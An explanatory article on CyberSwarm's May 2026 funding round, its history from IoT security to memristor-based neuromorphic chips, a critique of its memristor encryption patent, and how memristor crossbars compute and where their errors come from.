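# CyberSwarm's $50 million funding round and its memristor chips

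## What did CyberSwarm announce in May 2026?

In May 2026 CyberSwarm, a company that develops computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI), announced that it had closed a $50 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round of investment after seed money. The investment company Falanga Invest Perton led the round. CyberSwarm builds its chips around memristors, electronic components that keep their resistance after a voltage sets it. Mihai Raneti founded the company in 2017. Co-Investin's *CyberSwarm*, a profile on a European site for startups and investors, lists addresses in San Mateo, California, and in the Romanian cities of Bucharest and Ploiești.

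The fullest public account is *CyberSwarm raises $50 Million Series A to scale neuromorphic computing hardware*, published by the Romanian startup news site start-up.ro. CyberSwarm told the site that it would spend the money on research and development, more engineers, industry partnerships and a move towards commercial deployment. It wants to deploy its chips in the automotive, aerospace, defence, healthcare and robotics industries. The article does not break down the sum, so it is unclear whether most of it will go to research or to selling chips.

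Nearly everything in the article comes from the two parties to the deal, and no customer or outside engineer comments. Raneti describes neuromorphic computing, the brain-inspired approach his company follows, as a new layer between traditional and quantum computing. Ian Imrisek, the chief executive of Falanga Invest Perton, credits CyberSwarm with "deep technical expertise, original intellectual property, and a long-term vision". The article is decent evidence that the two companies announced a deal of this size, but it gives almost no evidence of how well the chips work.

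### The ideas behind the chips

Nearly all computers store data in one place and calculate in another, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described it in 1945. The processor fetches numbers from memory, multiplies or adds them, sends the result back and fetches more. On its web page *Traditional computing*, CyberSwarm compares this to a room with the data storage on one side and the processing unit on the other, where the constant back and forth takes time and energy. The comparison is fair but omits caches, the small, fast memories next to the calculating circuits in modern processors. Caches save many of these trips and work very well for most software, but less well for neural networks.

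A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number for how strongly one unit influences another. To work out its output, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. Take a unit with incoming signals of 0.5, 1 and 0.2, and weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 1:

0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3

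A layer of 1,000 such units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights. If each weight takes one byte and the weights do not fit in the cache, the processor has to fetch a megabyte for every set of inputs, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication. Data centres reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that each weight they fetch serves all of them. A drone that has to react to its own camera picture has no other requests to combine with its own. This is one reason companies with unusual memory designs tend to aim at vehicles, robots and other devices outside the data centre, as CyberSwarm does.

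A memristor can avoid the need to fetch weights from memory. It has two terminals, like an ordinary resistor, but a strong enough voltage changes its material and therefore its resistance. A weaker voltage lets a circuit read the resistance without changing it. By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is the inverse of resistance. At 0.2 volts, a memristor with a conductance of 50 microsiemens passes a current of 10 microamperes. If the voltage represents an incoming signal and the conductance represents a weight, the current represents their product, and the weight stays where it is stored. Engineers call this in-memory computing.

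Beyond fast multiplication, CyberSwarm says it aims for "real-time learning directly in hardware systems". Learning changes a network's weights, which stay fixed during inference, when a trained network runs on new data.

Suppose the unit above should have produced 0.5 instead of 0.3. A simple learning rule takes the error of 0.2, multiplies it by each incoming signal and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result to the matching weight. The weights become 0.81, −0.28 and 1.004, and the output rises to about 0.326. Training repeats this correction many times. A chip that only performs inference needs memristors that hold a setting well. A chip that learns this way also needs memristors that a circuit can raise or lower repeatedly, sometimes by less than one per cent. This is much harder for a physical device, and the announcement contains no figures on whether CyberSwarm's memristors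 can do it.

"Neuromorphic" is a broader term than "memristor". It covers hardware that borrows some feature of the brain, such as storing and processing data in the same place or signalling with short pulses called spikes, so it doesn't tell a buyer what is inside the chip. For example, a supercomputer at the Technical University of Dresden contains 35,000 neuromorphic chips called SpiNNaker2, with over five million processor cores in total, according to *Brain-Tech in action*, an article from EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience. These chips are digital processors, whereas memristor chips compute with the resistance of a material. CyberSwarm and the Dresden engineers can both call their work neuromorphic, but evidence that one approach works is only weak evidence that the other does.

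### What the announcement leaves out

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors. Seed money comes first and covers the early work. The Series A follows, typically once the company has something to show, and later rounds are called Series B, C and so on. These labels have no legal force, and rounds with the same letter differ enormously in size.

The most important number missing from start-up.ro's article is the valuation, the price that the parties put on the company as a whole. It determines how much of the company the new investors get:

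investors' share = money invested ÷ valuation after the investment

Without the valuation, we can't tell what share of CyberSwarm the $50 million buys or how highly the investors rate its technology. The share would be a quarter at a valuation of $200 million and half at $100 million, which could leave the founder without control of the company.

Falanga Invest Perton is also the only investor the article names for this round. The article says Draper Associates, a venture capital firm, has backed CyberSwarm since 2018, but not whether it invested this time. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most, and the phrase "led by" normally suggests that others took part. There may have been several other investors in this round or none, so it is unclear how much of the $50 million is Falanga's.

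A company that has "closed" a round has a completed agreement with its investors, but it may not have all of the cash yet. Some investors pay in stages, called tranches, and release the later ones only when the company reaches agreed milestones, such as a working chip. A $50 million round can be announced the same way whether the company receives $10 million or the full amount up front, but the difference affects how soon it can hire engineers and pay for chip manufacturing.

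Funding rounds can also grow after they are first announced. Axelera AI, a Dutch startup that makes in-memory computing chips, first raised $27 million in its Series A. Some months later, new investors and more money from an existing one had brought the total to $50 million, according to RISC-V International's *Axelera AI increases its Series A funding round to $50m* (2023). No public information shows whether CyberSwarm's $50 million was raised in a similar way.

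A regulatory filing could settle some of this. Companies that sell shares privately in the United States under Regulation D must file a notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The deadline is 15 days after the first sale, according to *Swarm Defense Technologies, Inc. raised $1.4M*, an entry on an unrelated company by the funding tracker Innolope. The form shows the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors, but not the valuation.

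The amount a company offers and the amount it sells can differ widely. Equibles' *Swarmer, Inc*, a data page on another unrelated company, records a Form D from October 2025 for a $19.7 million offering, of which the company had sold $12.4 million, or 63 per cent. A similar entry for CyberSwarm would show whether the $50 million was a target or a sum that investors had already committed.

A web search found no Form D for CyberSwarm, but it did not cover EDGAR, the SEC's own database, so a filing may well exist. A company can also lawfully raise money without filing one, for instance by selling shares only to investors outside the United States. Not finding a Form D therefore doesn't suggest anything wrong with the round.

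The announcement gives even less detail about the product. It includes no product name, no date for a finished design, first delivery or volume production, and no specifications, such as the number of memristors on a chip, the energy per operation or the accuracy on a standard test. Other descriptions don't supply these details. Draper Associates' *CyberSwarm*, the venture capital firm's page on the company, refers to a "neuromorphic System-on-a-Chip", a single chip that combines the main parts of a computer, and mentions encryption as well as AI. Capital Factory's *CyberSwarm, Inc*, a profile on the site of a Texas startup investor, refers to "the first general-purpose neuromorphic engine". These could be descriptions of one chip or of two different plans.

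CyberSwarm has memristor-based prototypes in early customer trials, according to *From honeypots to hardware*, Harold's interview with Raneti for the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research. That fits the announcement's phrase "transition toward commercial deployment", which suggests the company was not yet selling chips in quantity.

### The lead investor

Very little is public about Falanga Invest Perton. The start-up.ro article describes it in one line as an investment company focused on technology, AI, healthcare, logistics and advanced computing, and names Imrisek as its chief executive. The article does not mention where the firm is based, how much money it manages, who provides that money or what else it has invested in.

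Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no other trace of Falanga or of Imrisek. The searches did not cover national company registers, where a private investment company would be most likely to appear. Many such companies manage the money of one family or a few individuals and have no reason to seek publicity. A firm may also be new or do business under another name. The lack of a public record therefore supports no conclusion about Falanga, good or bad. But outsiders can learn less from its backing than from that of a known chip investor, because they have no list of earlier investments by which to judge how well it chooses hardware companies.

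The same searches found no fuller press release and no news of CyberSwarm since May. Signalbase's *CyberSwarm Inc. Raises $5* (the headline is cut off partway through the sum), an entry on a site that tracks funding rounds, repeats the $50 million figure but gives no terms or investors. It is not independent confirmation. Draper Associates lists CyberSwarm among its current holdings without mentioning the Series A, but the page is a general company description, not a news item, so the omission means little.

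### How large the round is

$50 million is an ordinary sum for a startup with an unconventional chip. Normal Computing, another company in this field, raised the same amount in March 2026 with backing from Samsung's Catalyst venture fund, Fortune (2026) reported. Neurophos, a spinout from a Duke University laboratory that is developing AI chips that compute with light, raised $110 million in its own Series A, according to Duke University's *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A to Launch Exaflop-Scale Photonic AI Chips*.

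The closest comparison is Sparxity (formerly SpiNNcloud), the Dresden company behind the SpiNNaker2 machine. It closed a Series A in November 2026 that brought its total funding to $90 million, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) in The Next Web. By then, Sparxity already had a neuromorphic system running at large scale.

Academic research in the field receives much less money. *Building Computers That Think Like Brains* (2025), from Duke's Pratt School of Engineering, describes a five-year collaboration on neuromorphic computing among several institutions. The US Department of Energy is providing nearly $11 million for it, less than a quarter of CyberSwarm's round. The two sums pay for different things, since a university group does not have to bring a product to market.

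The $50 million round is about eight times the total CyberSwarm had raised before it, going by the company's Capital Factory profile. A copy from December 2025 lists $6.2 million raised to date and describes the company as "currently raising capital". The $6.2 million figure is uncertain, because companies normally supply the information in such profiles themselves, and outsiders can't see when CyberSwarm last updated the total. At least part of the profile was recent, since it lists a milestone from July 2025.

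If the $6.2 million figure is right, CyberSwarm had raised less than $800,000 a year since its founding in 2017. That would pay for a small team and some laboratory work, which makes it less surprising that the company was still at the prototype stage. Spread over four years, $50 million would come to $12.5 million a year, about sixteen times the earlier rate. Few companies grow that fast without trouble, and CyberSwarm would have to recruit most of the engineers it needed.

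A jump in funding is normal at this stage, but CyberSwarm's is steep. Runware, an AI startup with two Romanian founders, also raised a $50 million Series A, in December 2025. Dumitrescu's article for the news site Romania Insider, *Romanian AI startup Runware attracts USD 50 mln Series A funding*, puts the company's total at $66 million, so the round was roughly three times the $16 million or so it had raised before. The article names the lead investor, Dawn Capital, and four others, including Comcast Ventures and Insight Partners, which makes Runware's backers far easier to look up than CyberSwarm's.

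## How did a cybersecurity company come to make neuromorphic chips?

CyberSwarm started out protecting the internet of things (IoT), the cameras, sensors and household devices that connect to a network. Many of them have too little computing power or battery life for strong security software. In 2016, malware called Mirai hijacked large numbers of these devices and used them to flood the servers of Twitter, Netflix and PayPal with traffic. *Method and system for data validation using memristors* (Ionescu, Dumitru and colleagues, 2022), a CyberSwarm encryption patent, gives Mirai as an example of the problem.

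Raneti's answer was a processor that would let each device defend itself. At the end of 2017, the company told Business Review, a Romanian magazine, that the processor had been "just a sketch" in January and was now in development. The company was testing a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers can try, and negotiating advance sales with a large corporation. No public source shows that those talks led to a sale.

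The company also told the magazine that it had "patented some pieces of the puzzle", which was premature. Its first cybersecurity patent, *Cyber security system for internet of things connected devices*, began with a provisional application on 31 October 2017, which reserved a filing date but gave no right to stop anyone copying the invention. The US patent office granted the patent in April 2021.

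The invention is a box of fairly ordinary parts, with no new processor and no memristors. It sits on the cable between a router and the devices behind it, and contains a relay, a switch that can physically break the line. The relay starts open, so the devices are offline. A controller monitors the traffic on the router's side and closes the relay for a while if it detects nothing malicious for a set time. If it detects malicious traffic, it keeps the relay open and can warn the owner by text message. The owner can also text a command to connect the devices, and the box checks both the phone number and the wording before connecting them.

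*Cyber security system for networked devices* (Ionescu, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025), the European version of the patent, compares the box with older relay systems that normally leave the line connected. A device that is offline by default is harder to attack, but the arrangement suits a sensor that reports once an hour much better than a security camera that streams all day. The box also still has to recognise malicious traffic.

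The first outside money came from Draper Associates, the firm of the American venture capitalist Tim Draper. A speaker biography of Raneti in Revista Cariere, a Romanian careers magazine, puts the seed investment at €1 million. Co-Investin dates the seed round to September 2017, but start-up.ro says Draper has backed the company since 2018. The earlier date is more likely, because Business Review had reported the investment by the end of 2017. The money may have arrived some months after the agreement, which would explain the difference.

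### An American company with Romanian laboratories

CyberSwarm, Inc. is legally American because Raneti set it up in the United States, and most of its patents list an address in San Mateo, near San Francisco. People call it Romanian because it does its research in Romania. Five of the six inventors on the encryption patent list addresses in Ploiești, an industrial city north of Bucharest, and the sixth lists one in Bucharest. Draper Associates gives the company's location as Prahova, the county around Ploiești, and the first cybersecurity patent lists a Ploiești address for the company itself.

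Databases can easily misidentify where a company does its research. *Cyberswarm Patents* (2023), an overview by the patent analytics firm GreyB, names the United States as CyberSwarm's main research centre, probably because the company files most of its patents there. GreyB counts ten American filings and three European ones. Companies file where they want protection, so the inventors' addresses are a better guide to where the work took place.

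Startups often incorporate in the United States and keep their laboratory abroad, because American venture investors know the country's law and standard contracts, while engineers cost less elsewhere. Raneti seems to have seen advantages in both places. In Fortech Investments' podcast episode *You cannot put a price on vision or dreams*, he discusses why Eastern European founders should look west for investors, and how being unnoticed by Silicon Valley gave his company room to innovate.

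CyberSwarm works with two public institutes in Romania, the National Institute for Research and Development in Microtechnologies and the National Institute of Materials Physics. Memristor research needs clean rooms and machines that deposit very thin films, which a startup with €1 million could hardly have afforded. The institutes probably also supplied many of the people. According to Revista Cariere, more than 20 people with doctorates had contributed to the project, but CyberSwarm had only 15 employees, including the business staff.

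Aurelian-Catalin Galca, one of the inventors on the early memristor patents, lists an address in Măgurele, the town outside Bucharest where the materials institute is based. CyberSwarm is the only owner listed on the patents, so the institutes don't appear to hold a share in them. Public documents don't show what the institutes received in return.

According to Revista Cariere, Raneti has bachelor's degrees in electromechanical engineering and psychology, and worked as a senior IT manager before founding an IT company. He is not an inventor on any of the 15 patents and applications that GreyB lists. The central technical figure is Viorel Dumitru, who is listed as chief scientist on CyberSwarm's team page and is an inventor on all the memristor patents described here. The team page is undated and may be incomplete, but it shows seven people, three of them in scientific or engineering jobs,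 which suggests that the company relies heavily on its partners.

### When the company turned to AI

Nan (2025) writes in *Our Journey to Revolutionize AI*, a post on CyberSwarm's site, that Raneti "initially focused on cybersecurity in 2017". While working on "a particularly complex hardware challenge", the company decided that conventional computer designs were inadequate and began building neural networks in hardware. Nan does not say what the challenge was or when this happened.

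The patents give better dates. The table shows when CyberSwarm first filed each invention, including provisional applications.

| First filing | Invention | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2017 | Relay that disconnects devices from a network | Cybersecurity |
| 11 June 2018 | Grid of electronic synapses, and a memory element that can serve in it | AI and memory |
| 23 October 2018 | Memory device with many resistance states | Memory |
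| 5 August 2019 | Encryption keys from memristors | Cybersecurity |
| 1 November 2019 | Encryption keys from a wider range of devices | Cybersecurity |

The work on AI hardware had therefore begun by June 2018, less than eight months after the relay filing and more than a year before the first encryption filing. *Synapse Array* (Dumitru, Besleaga Stan and colleagues, 2019), the June application, is about AI in smartphones, smart glasses and watches. It proposes training a neural network on powerful computers and then building the finished weights into the device, because in many situations a device "does not need to be able to learn by itself". By 2026, however, the company was advertising hardware that learns while in use.

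The hardware challenge may have been recognizing attacks. In their encryption patent, Ionescu and Dumitru complain that most security software looks for patterns from past attacks and so misses new kinds. A neural network might do better, and one that ran on a low-power chip could fit inside a small device. Revista Cariere's biography supports this guess, since it describes a "neuromorphic System-on-a-Chip dedicated to cybersecurity" and hardware neural networks for the same purpose. The biography is undated, but it seems to come from a middle stage, when the company had adopted neuromorphic technology but was still aiming at the cybersecurity market.

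Public descriptions of CyberSwarm changed later. By 2023, Career Show's *Mihai Raneti*, a speaker page for a Bulgarian event, called it "a neuromorphic engineering company". GreyB's overview from the same year still described a processor for cybersecurity, perhaps because it drew on an old company description. By 2025, CyberSwarm was looking for customers outside security. Its Capital Factory profile lists a Japanese car manufacturer as a paying customer from July of that year and mentions other contracts in healthcare and drones.

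Harold describes the original business as cybersecurity software, which is hard to reconcile with the processor CyberSwarm announced in 2017 or with the relay box. The company may have had an earlier software product, but the public record from that year is about hardware.

CyberSwarm didn't abandon security altogether. The European Patent Office granted the relay patent on 26 March 2025, one day after Nan's post about the company's move to neuromorphic computing. Draper Associates still describes a chip that combines AI with encryption.

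### How two memristors could share a key

The encryption patent is the clearest link between the two businesses, because it uses memristors for security. Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of characters that the receiver also needs to unscramble it. It is hard to get the key to the receiver without anyone else seeing it. CyberSwarm's idea is for both sides to make the key themselves, from memristors that respond in the same way.

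The sender first sets its memristors and then reads their resistance. Their resistance depends on the reading voltage, so a single setting can give many readings. In one example, the resistance falls from about 3,900 ohms at 0.1 volts to 600 ohms at 3 volts. A table then maps each reading to characters. In the patent's examples, 900 to 1,000 ohms becomes "A", 2,500 to 3,000 ohms becomes "x25" and 4,000 to 5,000 ohms becomes "G5hGtrt563".

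Suppose the sender reads a memristor at 0.4 volts and gets a resistance between 2,500 and 3,000 ohms, which gives the string "x25". The sender then applies 6 volts for one second, which changes the memristor's resistance, and reads it again at 0.4 volts. The second reading is between 4,000 and 5,000 ohms, which gives "G5hGtrt563". Joining the two strings makes a 13-character key.

The sender encrypts its message with this key and sends the result over an ordinary network cable. It sends the list of voltages separately, over a mobile phone network. The receiver applies those voltages to its own memristor, looks up the readings in a matching table and gets the same 13 characters. The key is never sent, and someone who intercepts both the message and the voltages still lacks the memristor and the table needed to work out the key from the voltages.

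### Problems with the scheme

Memristors vary from one to the next, even when manufacturers try to make them identical. The resistance bands in the table allow for some of this variation. If the sender reads 2,750 ohms, the receiver can be off by up to 250 ohms, or 9 per cent, and still get "x25". But if the sender reads 2,980 ohms, a receiver reading one per cent higher gets about 3,010 ohms and the wrong characters.

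The key is wrong if even one reading fails to match. If each reading had a 99 per cent chance of matching, a key made from 100 readings would be right only 37 per cent of the time. Wider bands would reduce the errors but also leave an attacker fewer possibilities to guess. The range from 600 to 3,900 ohms fits 33 bands of 100 ohms, but only six full bands of 500 ohms.

Ionescu and colleagues offer another way to deal with memristors that aren't identical. The sender can transmit different voltages from the ones it used itself. In their example, the first device makes its key with 0.3 and 0.1 volts, and the second makes the same key with 0.6 and 0.3 volts. This works as long as someone has measured both devices and knows which voltages correspond.

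This solution has a weakness, because the sender has to store the correspondence in a table. If the table lists the receiver's voltages next to the characters, a thief who copies it and intercepts the voltages can look up the key without owning a memristor. The patent suggests leaving the sender's voltages out of the table so that a hacker can't learn the state of the sender's memristors, but this doesn't protect the receiver's voltages if the table still contains them.

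The patent's defence against copying creates a further difficulty for CyberSwarm, which has to make at least two memristors that match. According to the patent, an attacker could hardly make a matching memristor because manufacturing conditions change from batch to batch. The material comes from sputtering, a process that knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle as a thin film, and the result depends on the wear of the equipment and the gas in the chamber. CyberSwarm could take its matching devices from the same batch, where conditions are more alike, but then others in the batch might match as well, and the company would have to control where all of them went.

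Other researchers use the variation as protection. UC Santa Barbara's *An Ionic Black Box* describes a memristor chip from Dmitri Strukov's group, designed to stop criminals from cloning connected devices. In general, a trusted computer records such a chip's responses in advance and later uses them to identify the chip, since no other chip would give the same ones. This needs one device that is hard to copy, whereas CyberSwarm's method needs a device that its maker can match but an attacker can't.

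Even well-matched memristors could stop matching in use, because resistance can change with age and temperature, and the two devices may be in very different places. When a key involves changing the memristor's setting, a lost phone message could also leave the sender with the new setting and the receiver with the old one. The mobile link adds cost to a cheap sensor, and an attacker who jams it can stop the receiver from decrypting anything.

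The patent's boldest claim is that the system can provide a one-time pad, a form of encryption that is mathematically impossible to break if the key is truly random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused, even in part. CyberSwarm's method, as described, doesn't meet these conditions. Someone with the table could find a string like "G5hGtrt563" by trying only the entries in it, instead of all the possible strings of ten letters and digits, of which there are more than 800 quadrillion. The same string also comes back whenever a reading falls in the same band.

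Deleting the key after each message does not solve this, because the same memristor and table can produce it again. Random voltages don't help either, because the sender transmits them. Only the memristors' responses are secret, and their number is limited. The patent's example grid has nine memristors, and the patent suggests 30 reading voltages, which makes 270 readings for each setting. Even if each reading were an independent choice among 33 bands, the 270 readings would supply enough secret material for a message of only about 170 characters. Real readings would supply less, because a memristor's resistance at 1.1 volts is easy to guess from its resistance at 1 volt.

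A more modest version for IoT devices is easier to believe. It uses one or a few memristors to make a key for a standard method such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which can protect long messages with a short key. But two devices can also store a secret number in ordinary memory and calculate new keys from it as needed. The memristor would be worth the extra trouble only if it were harder to steal secrets from than that memory.

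CyberSwarm says in the patent that it placed two such systems at two endpoints to demonstrate the idea, but gives no error rate and no count of matched pairs. The grant doesn't show how reliably the method works, because patent examiners mainly judge whether an invention is new and not obvious and do not test prototypes. A second patent, *Secure communication system and method* (Dumitru, Pircalabu and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to any component whose current does not rise in proportion to the voltage. Some of these components may be easier to match than memristors, but an attacker could probably match them more easily too.

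Small differences matter less in neural networks than in encryption. If the weight of 0.8 in the earlier example came out as 0.82, the unit's output would be 0.31 instead of 0.3, and in a large network many such errors partly cancel out. In an encryption key, a difference of the same size can make the whole message unreadable. CyberSwarm does not give this as its reason for turning to AI, but it is a good reason to expect imperfect memristors to be more useful in AI than in encryption.

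## How does a grid of memristors compute?

One memristor can multiply two numbers, and a grid of them, called a crossbar, can also add up the products. The rows are wires that carry the incoming signals as voltages, the columns are wires that collect the results as currents, and a memristor connects row and column at each crossing.

Two laws of physics do the arithmetic. Ohm's law, in symbols I = GV, gives the current through each memristor. Kirchhoff's current law states that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, so the current at the end of a column is the sum of the currents from all its memristors. For column j:

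I<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> G<sub>ij</sub>V<sub>i</sub> = G<sub>1j</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + G<sub>2j</sub>V<sub>2</sub> + …

Here V<sub>i</sub> is the voltage on row i and G<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance of the memristor where row i crosses column j. The equation holds if a circuit keeps the end of each column at zero volts, so that the full input voltage falls across each memristor.

All the columns produce their sums at the same moment, so one reading multiplies a list of inputs (a vector) by the whole table of conductances (a matrix). This multiplication is most of the computation in running a neural network. A layer with N inputs and N units needs N² multiplications, and Halbritter's slides from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, *Neuromorfic Electronics @ BME*, describe a crossbar as doing all of them in a single step. For a 256-by-256 grid, that is 65,536 multiplications.

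### An example with a negative weight

Weights are often negative, but conductances can't be. Designers usually give each weight two memristors, one in a positive column and one in a negative column, and subtract the negative column's current from the positive column's.

The first two connections of the unit in the earlier example have incoming signals of 0.5 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3. If 0.2 volts represents a signal of 1 and 100 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts and the weights are 80 and −30 µS.

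| | Row 1 (0.1 V) | Row 2 (0.2 V) | Total current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive column | 100 µS, 10 µA | 50 µS, 10 µA | 20 µA |
| Negative column | 20 µS, 2 µA | 80 µS, 16 µA | 18 µA |
| Difference | 80 µS, 8 µA | −30 µS, −6 µA | 2 µA |

A signal of 1 and a weight of 1 would give 20 microamperes (µA), so 2 µA represents 0.1. This is the right answer, since 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.1.

Other pairs of conductances give the same weights. With 81 and 1 µS for the first weight and 1 and 31 µS for the second, the columns carry 8.3 and 6.3 µA, and the difference is still 2 µA. The memristors use about 2.1 microwatts instead of 6.4, because each one's power is its conductance times the square of the voltage across it.

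### What spoils the result

The result in the table is a small difference between two much larger currents, so small errors in the conductances can change it a lot. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, a critical review by Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues (2026), puts the typical spread in memristor resistance at 5 to 30 per cent. If each of the four memristors were off by a typical 5 per cent, independently of the others, the typical error in the result would be about 1.1 µA, more than half of the correct 2 µA. With the lower pairs of conductances, it would be about 0.5 µA.

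Chips reduce this error by setting a memristor, reading it and correcting it until it is close enough to the target. *A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical error of 0.5 µS when part of a chip at Tsinghua University was programmed to conductances between 2 and 20 µS. An error of that size in each memristor of the example would shift the result by about 0.16 µA, or 8 per cent. The repeated corrections take time and energy, but a chip that only performs inference rarely needs them.

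Even an accurately set memristor gives slightly different readings from one moment to the next. In many types, the current flows through a filament a few nanometres wide, and moving one atom can noticeably change the conductance, according to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Averaging four readings halves random noise but takes four times as long.

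Errors can also build up when one multiplication feeds the next. Jiao and colleagues used their chip to reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements, in 20 rounds with two matrix multiplications each. After the last round, the average squared error in one test was about 370 times as large as in the same calculation in software. The team then changed the matrix to rely on the memristors' most stable settings and represented the signal so that more of its values were zero. Together, these changes cut the multiplication errors more than eightfold. A neural network also passes errors from layer to layer, though it tolerates small ones better than an encryption key does.

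The conductances may drift over months or years. If all four memristors in the example lost 5 per cent, the result would fall to 1.9 µA, and the chip could correct it by scaling up every output. If only the 100 µS memristor fell to 90 µS, the result would halve to 1 µA. Scaling every output would not correct this error, so the chip would have to reprogram that memristor from a copy of the weight stored elsewhere. Some memristors keep their settings for ten years or more at room temperature, but Sadoun and colleagues warn that heat shortens this time. This is a concern for cars, one of CyberSwarm's intended markets.

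The wires also cause errors, because their resistance makes the voltage fall along each row. Suppose a row starts at 0.2 volts and has memristors of 50 µS, with one ohm of wire between neighbours. The last memristor gets about 0.18 volts in a row of 64, 0.14 volts in a row of 128 and 0.06 volts in a row of 256. Sadoun and colleagues put the practical limit at about 256 to 512 rows. Chips can reach such sizes by using lower conductances, which draw less current, or by feeding each row from both ends. Engineers can also calculate the loss in advance and set the affected memristors to higher conductances to compensate.

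The crossbar equation holds only if a memristor has the same conductance at every reading voltage, but conductance varies more with voltage when it is set very low. The weight then depends on the input signal. Many chips avoid this problem by keeping the voltage fixed and using a longer pulse for a larger input. CyberSwarm's encryption scheme makes use of the variation, because each voltage gives a new reading to build a key from.

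The last source of error is current that takes the wrong route. Suppose a grid of two rows and two columns has a top-left memristor with a conductance of 1 µS and three others of 90 µS each. To read the top-left one, a circuit puts a voltage on the top row, measures the current in the left column and leaves the other two wires unconnected. Some current also reaches the left column through the top-right, bottom-right and bottom-left memristors in turn. In series, these three conduct like a single 30 µS memristor, so the reading is 31 µS instead of 1 µS.

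These stray paths matter most when a chip reads or sets one memristor at a time. During a multiplication, the chip drives all the rows and holds all the columns at zero volts, so little voltage pushes current along stray paths.

The usual remedy is to put a transistor in series with each memristor to block current through the cells not in use. According to *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing*, a cell typically covers 4F² without a transistor and 12F² with one, where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. The transistor therefore triples the cell's area, so a chip of the same size holds a third as many weights.

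*RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* explains that simpler two-terminal selectors can replace the transistor, but they need extra voltage and vary from one to the next. Chipmakers can also make the transistors from a thin film above the silicon, such as indium gallium zinc oxide (IGZO), a material that CyberSwarm's patents use for memory elements.

### Why converting signals is expensive

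Because the rest of a computer is nearly always digital, a memristor chip has to turn numbers into voltages or pulses before each multiplication and turn the resulting currents back into numbers afterwards. Analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) do the second job, and they can use more energy than the grid itself. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, put the ADCs' share at up to 60 per cent of the total energy in state-of-the-art chips. If ADCs use 60 per cent of a chip's energy, even a grid that used none would reduce the total by at most 40 per cent.

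ADCs take up a lot of chip area and power partly because a column's sum has a much wider range than any of its weights. Sadoun and colleagues give the example of a column with 256 memristors, each with 32 possible settings. Even if each input is only on or off, the column has roughly 32 × 256 = 8,192 possible sums. Telling them all apart takes a 13-bit converter, although each memristor stores only 5 bits.

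Each additional bit requires the converter to detect a difference half as large. Where random noise sets the limit, this takes about four times the energy, for the same reason that halving noise by averaging takes four readings. By this rule, a 13-bit converter needs about 1,000 (4<sup>5</sup>) times the energy of an 8-bit one. Chips therefore use fewer bits, which causes some rounding.

Supplying the inputs also takes power, space and time. Giving each row its own precise voltage would take many digital-to-analogue converters, which use a lot of power and space. Pulses of different lengths are simpler to produce, but an 8-bit input can then need 256 time steps. Sending the eight bits one after another takes only eight steps, but the chip may have to convert every column's output eight times and combine the results digitally.

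Large grids make better use of their converters. A column needs one conversion per reading whether it has 16 rows or 256, so 256 rows give sixteen times as many multiplications per conversion. But a larger grid also loses more voltage in its wires and produces a wider range of sums. Multiplication in a memristor can take very little energy, but a complete memristor chip saves much less than that suggests, in large part because of this tradeoff.

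Better converters can use less energy. Kavishwar and Shanbhag simulated a column with 256 rows, where every input and weight was randomly 0 or 1. The sums could range from 0 to 256, but most fell near 64. Fitting the converter's steps to the sums that actually occur gave more accurate results than earlier methods, with three fewer bits. If the fourfold rule applied throughout, removing three bits would cut the converter's energy use by a factor of 64. Their simulation used ordinary chip memory, and they caution that memristors may need a more complex model.

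*Memristor-based adaptive analog-to-digital conversion for efficient and accurate compute-in-memory* (Hong, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a converter that itself contains memristors. The researchers estimate that it uses about a fifteenth of the energy of the best existing designs. However, memristor errors then affect the converter too. In simulations of an image recognition network with 6-bit converters, a one per cent variation in the memristors reduced accuracy from 67.5 to 59.0 per cent. Using converters in pairs raised it to 65.5 per cent but required extra hardware.

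### In-memory computing, spikes and learning

On its technology page, CyberSwarm describes hardware that combines memory and processing, works with analogue signals and "learns and evolves" like a brain. Learning is a separate feature, because a chip can compute in memory without it. In the example above, the crossbar gives its answer without changing any conductance.

In-memory computing means doing arithmetic in the memory itself, and it doesn't require memristors. Engineers have also built such chips with SRAM, the fast memory in ordinary processors. SRAM takes more space and loses its contents without power, but it avoids most of the variation and wear of memristors.

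Spiking is a way for the units in a network to send signals. In the networks described so far, a unit calculates a number and passes it on. A spiking unit instead collects incoming pulses and sends one of its own when their total reaches a threshold. The number of pulses or their timing can carry information. Sadoun and colleagues point out that Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses spikes but stores its weights in SRAM and does no analogue in-memory multiplication.

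Combining spikes with a crossbar has a drawback and an advantage. Spikes can save energy because inactive units send nothing. In an event camera, whose pixels respond only to changes in brightness, fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels typically send a signal in a given millisecond. A standard crossbar would still convert the output of every column, losing much of that saving. But a spiking chip only has to detect whether a column's signal has reached the threshold, and a simple one-bit circuit can do that instead of a full converter.

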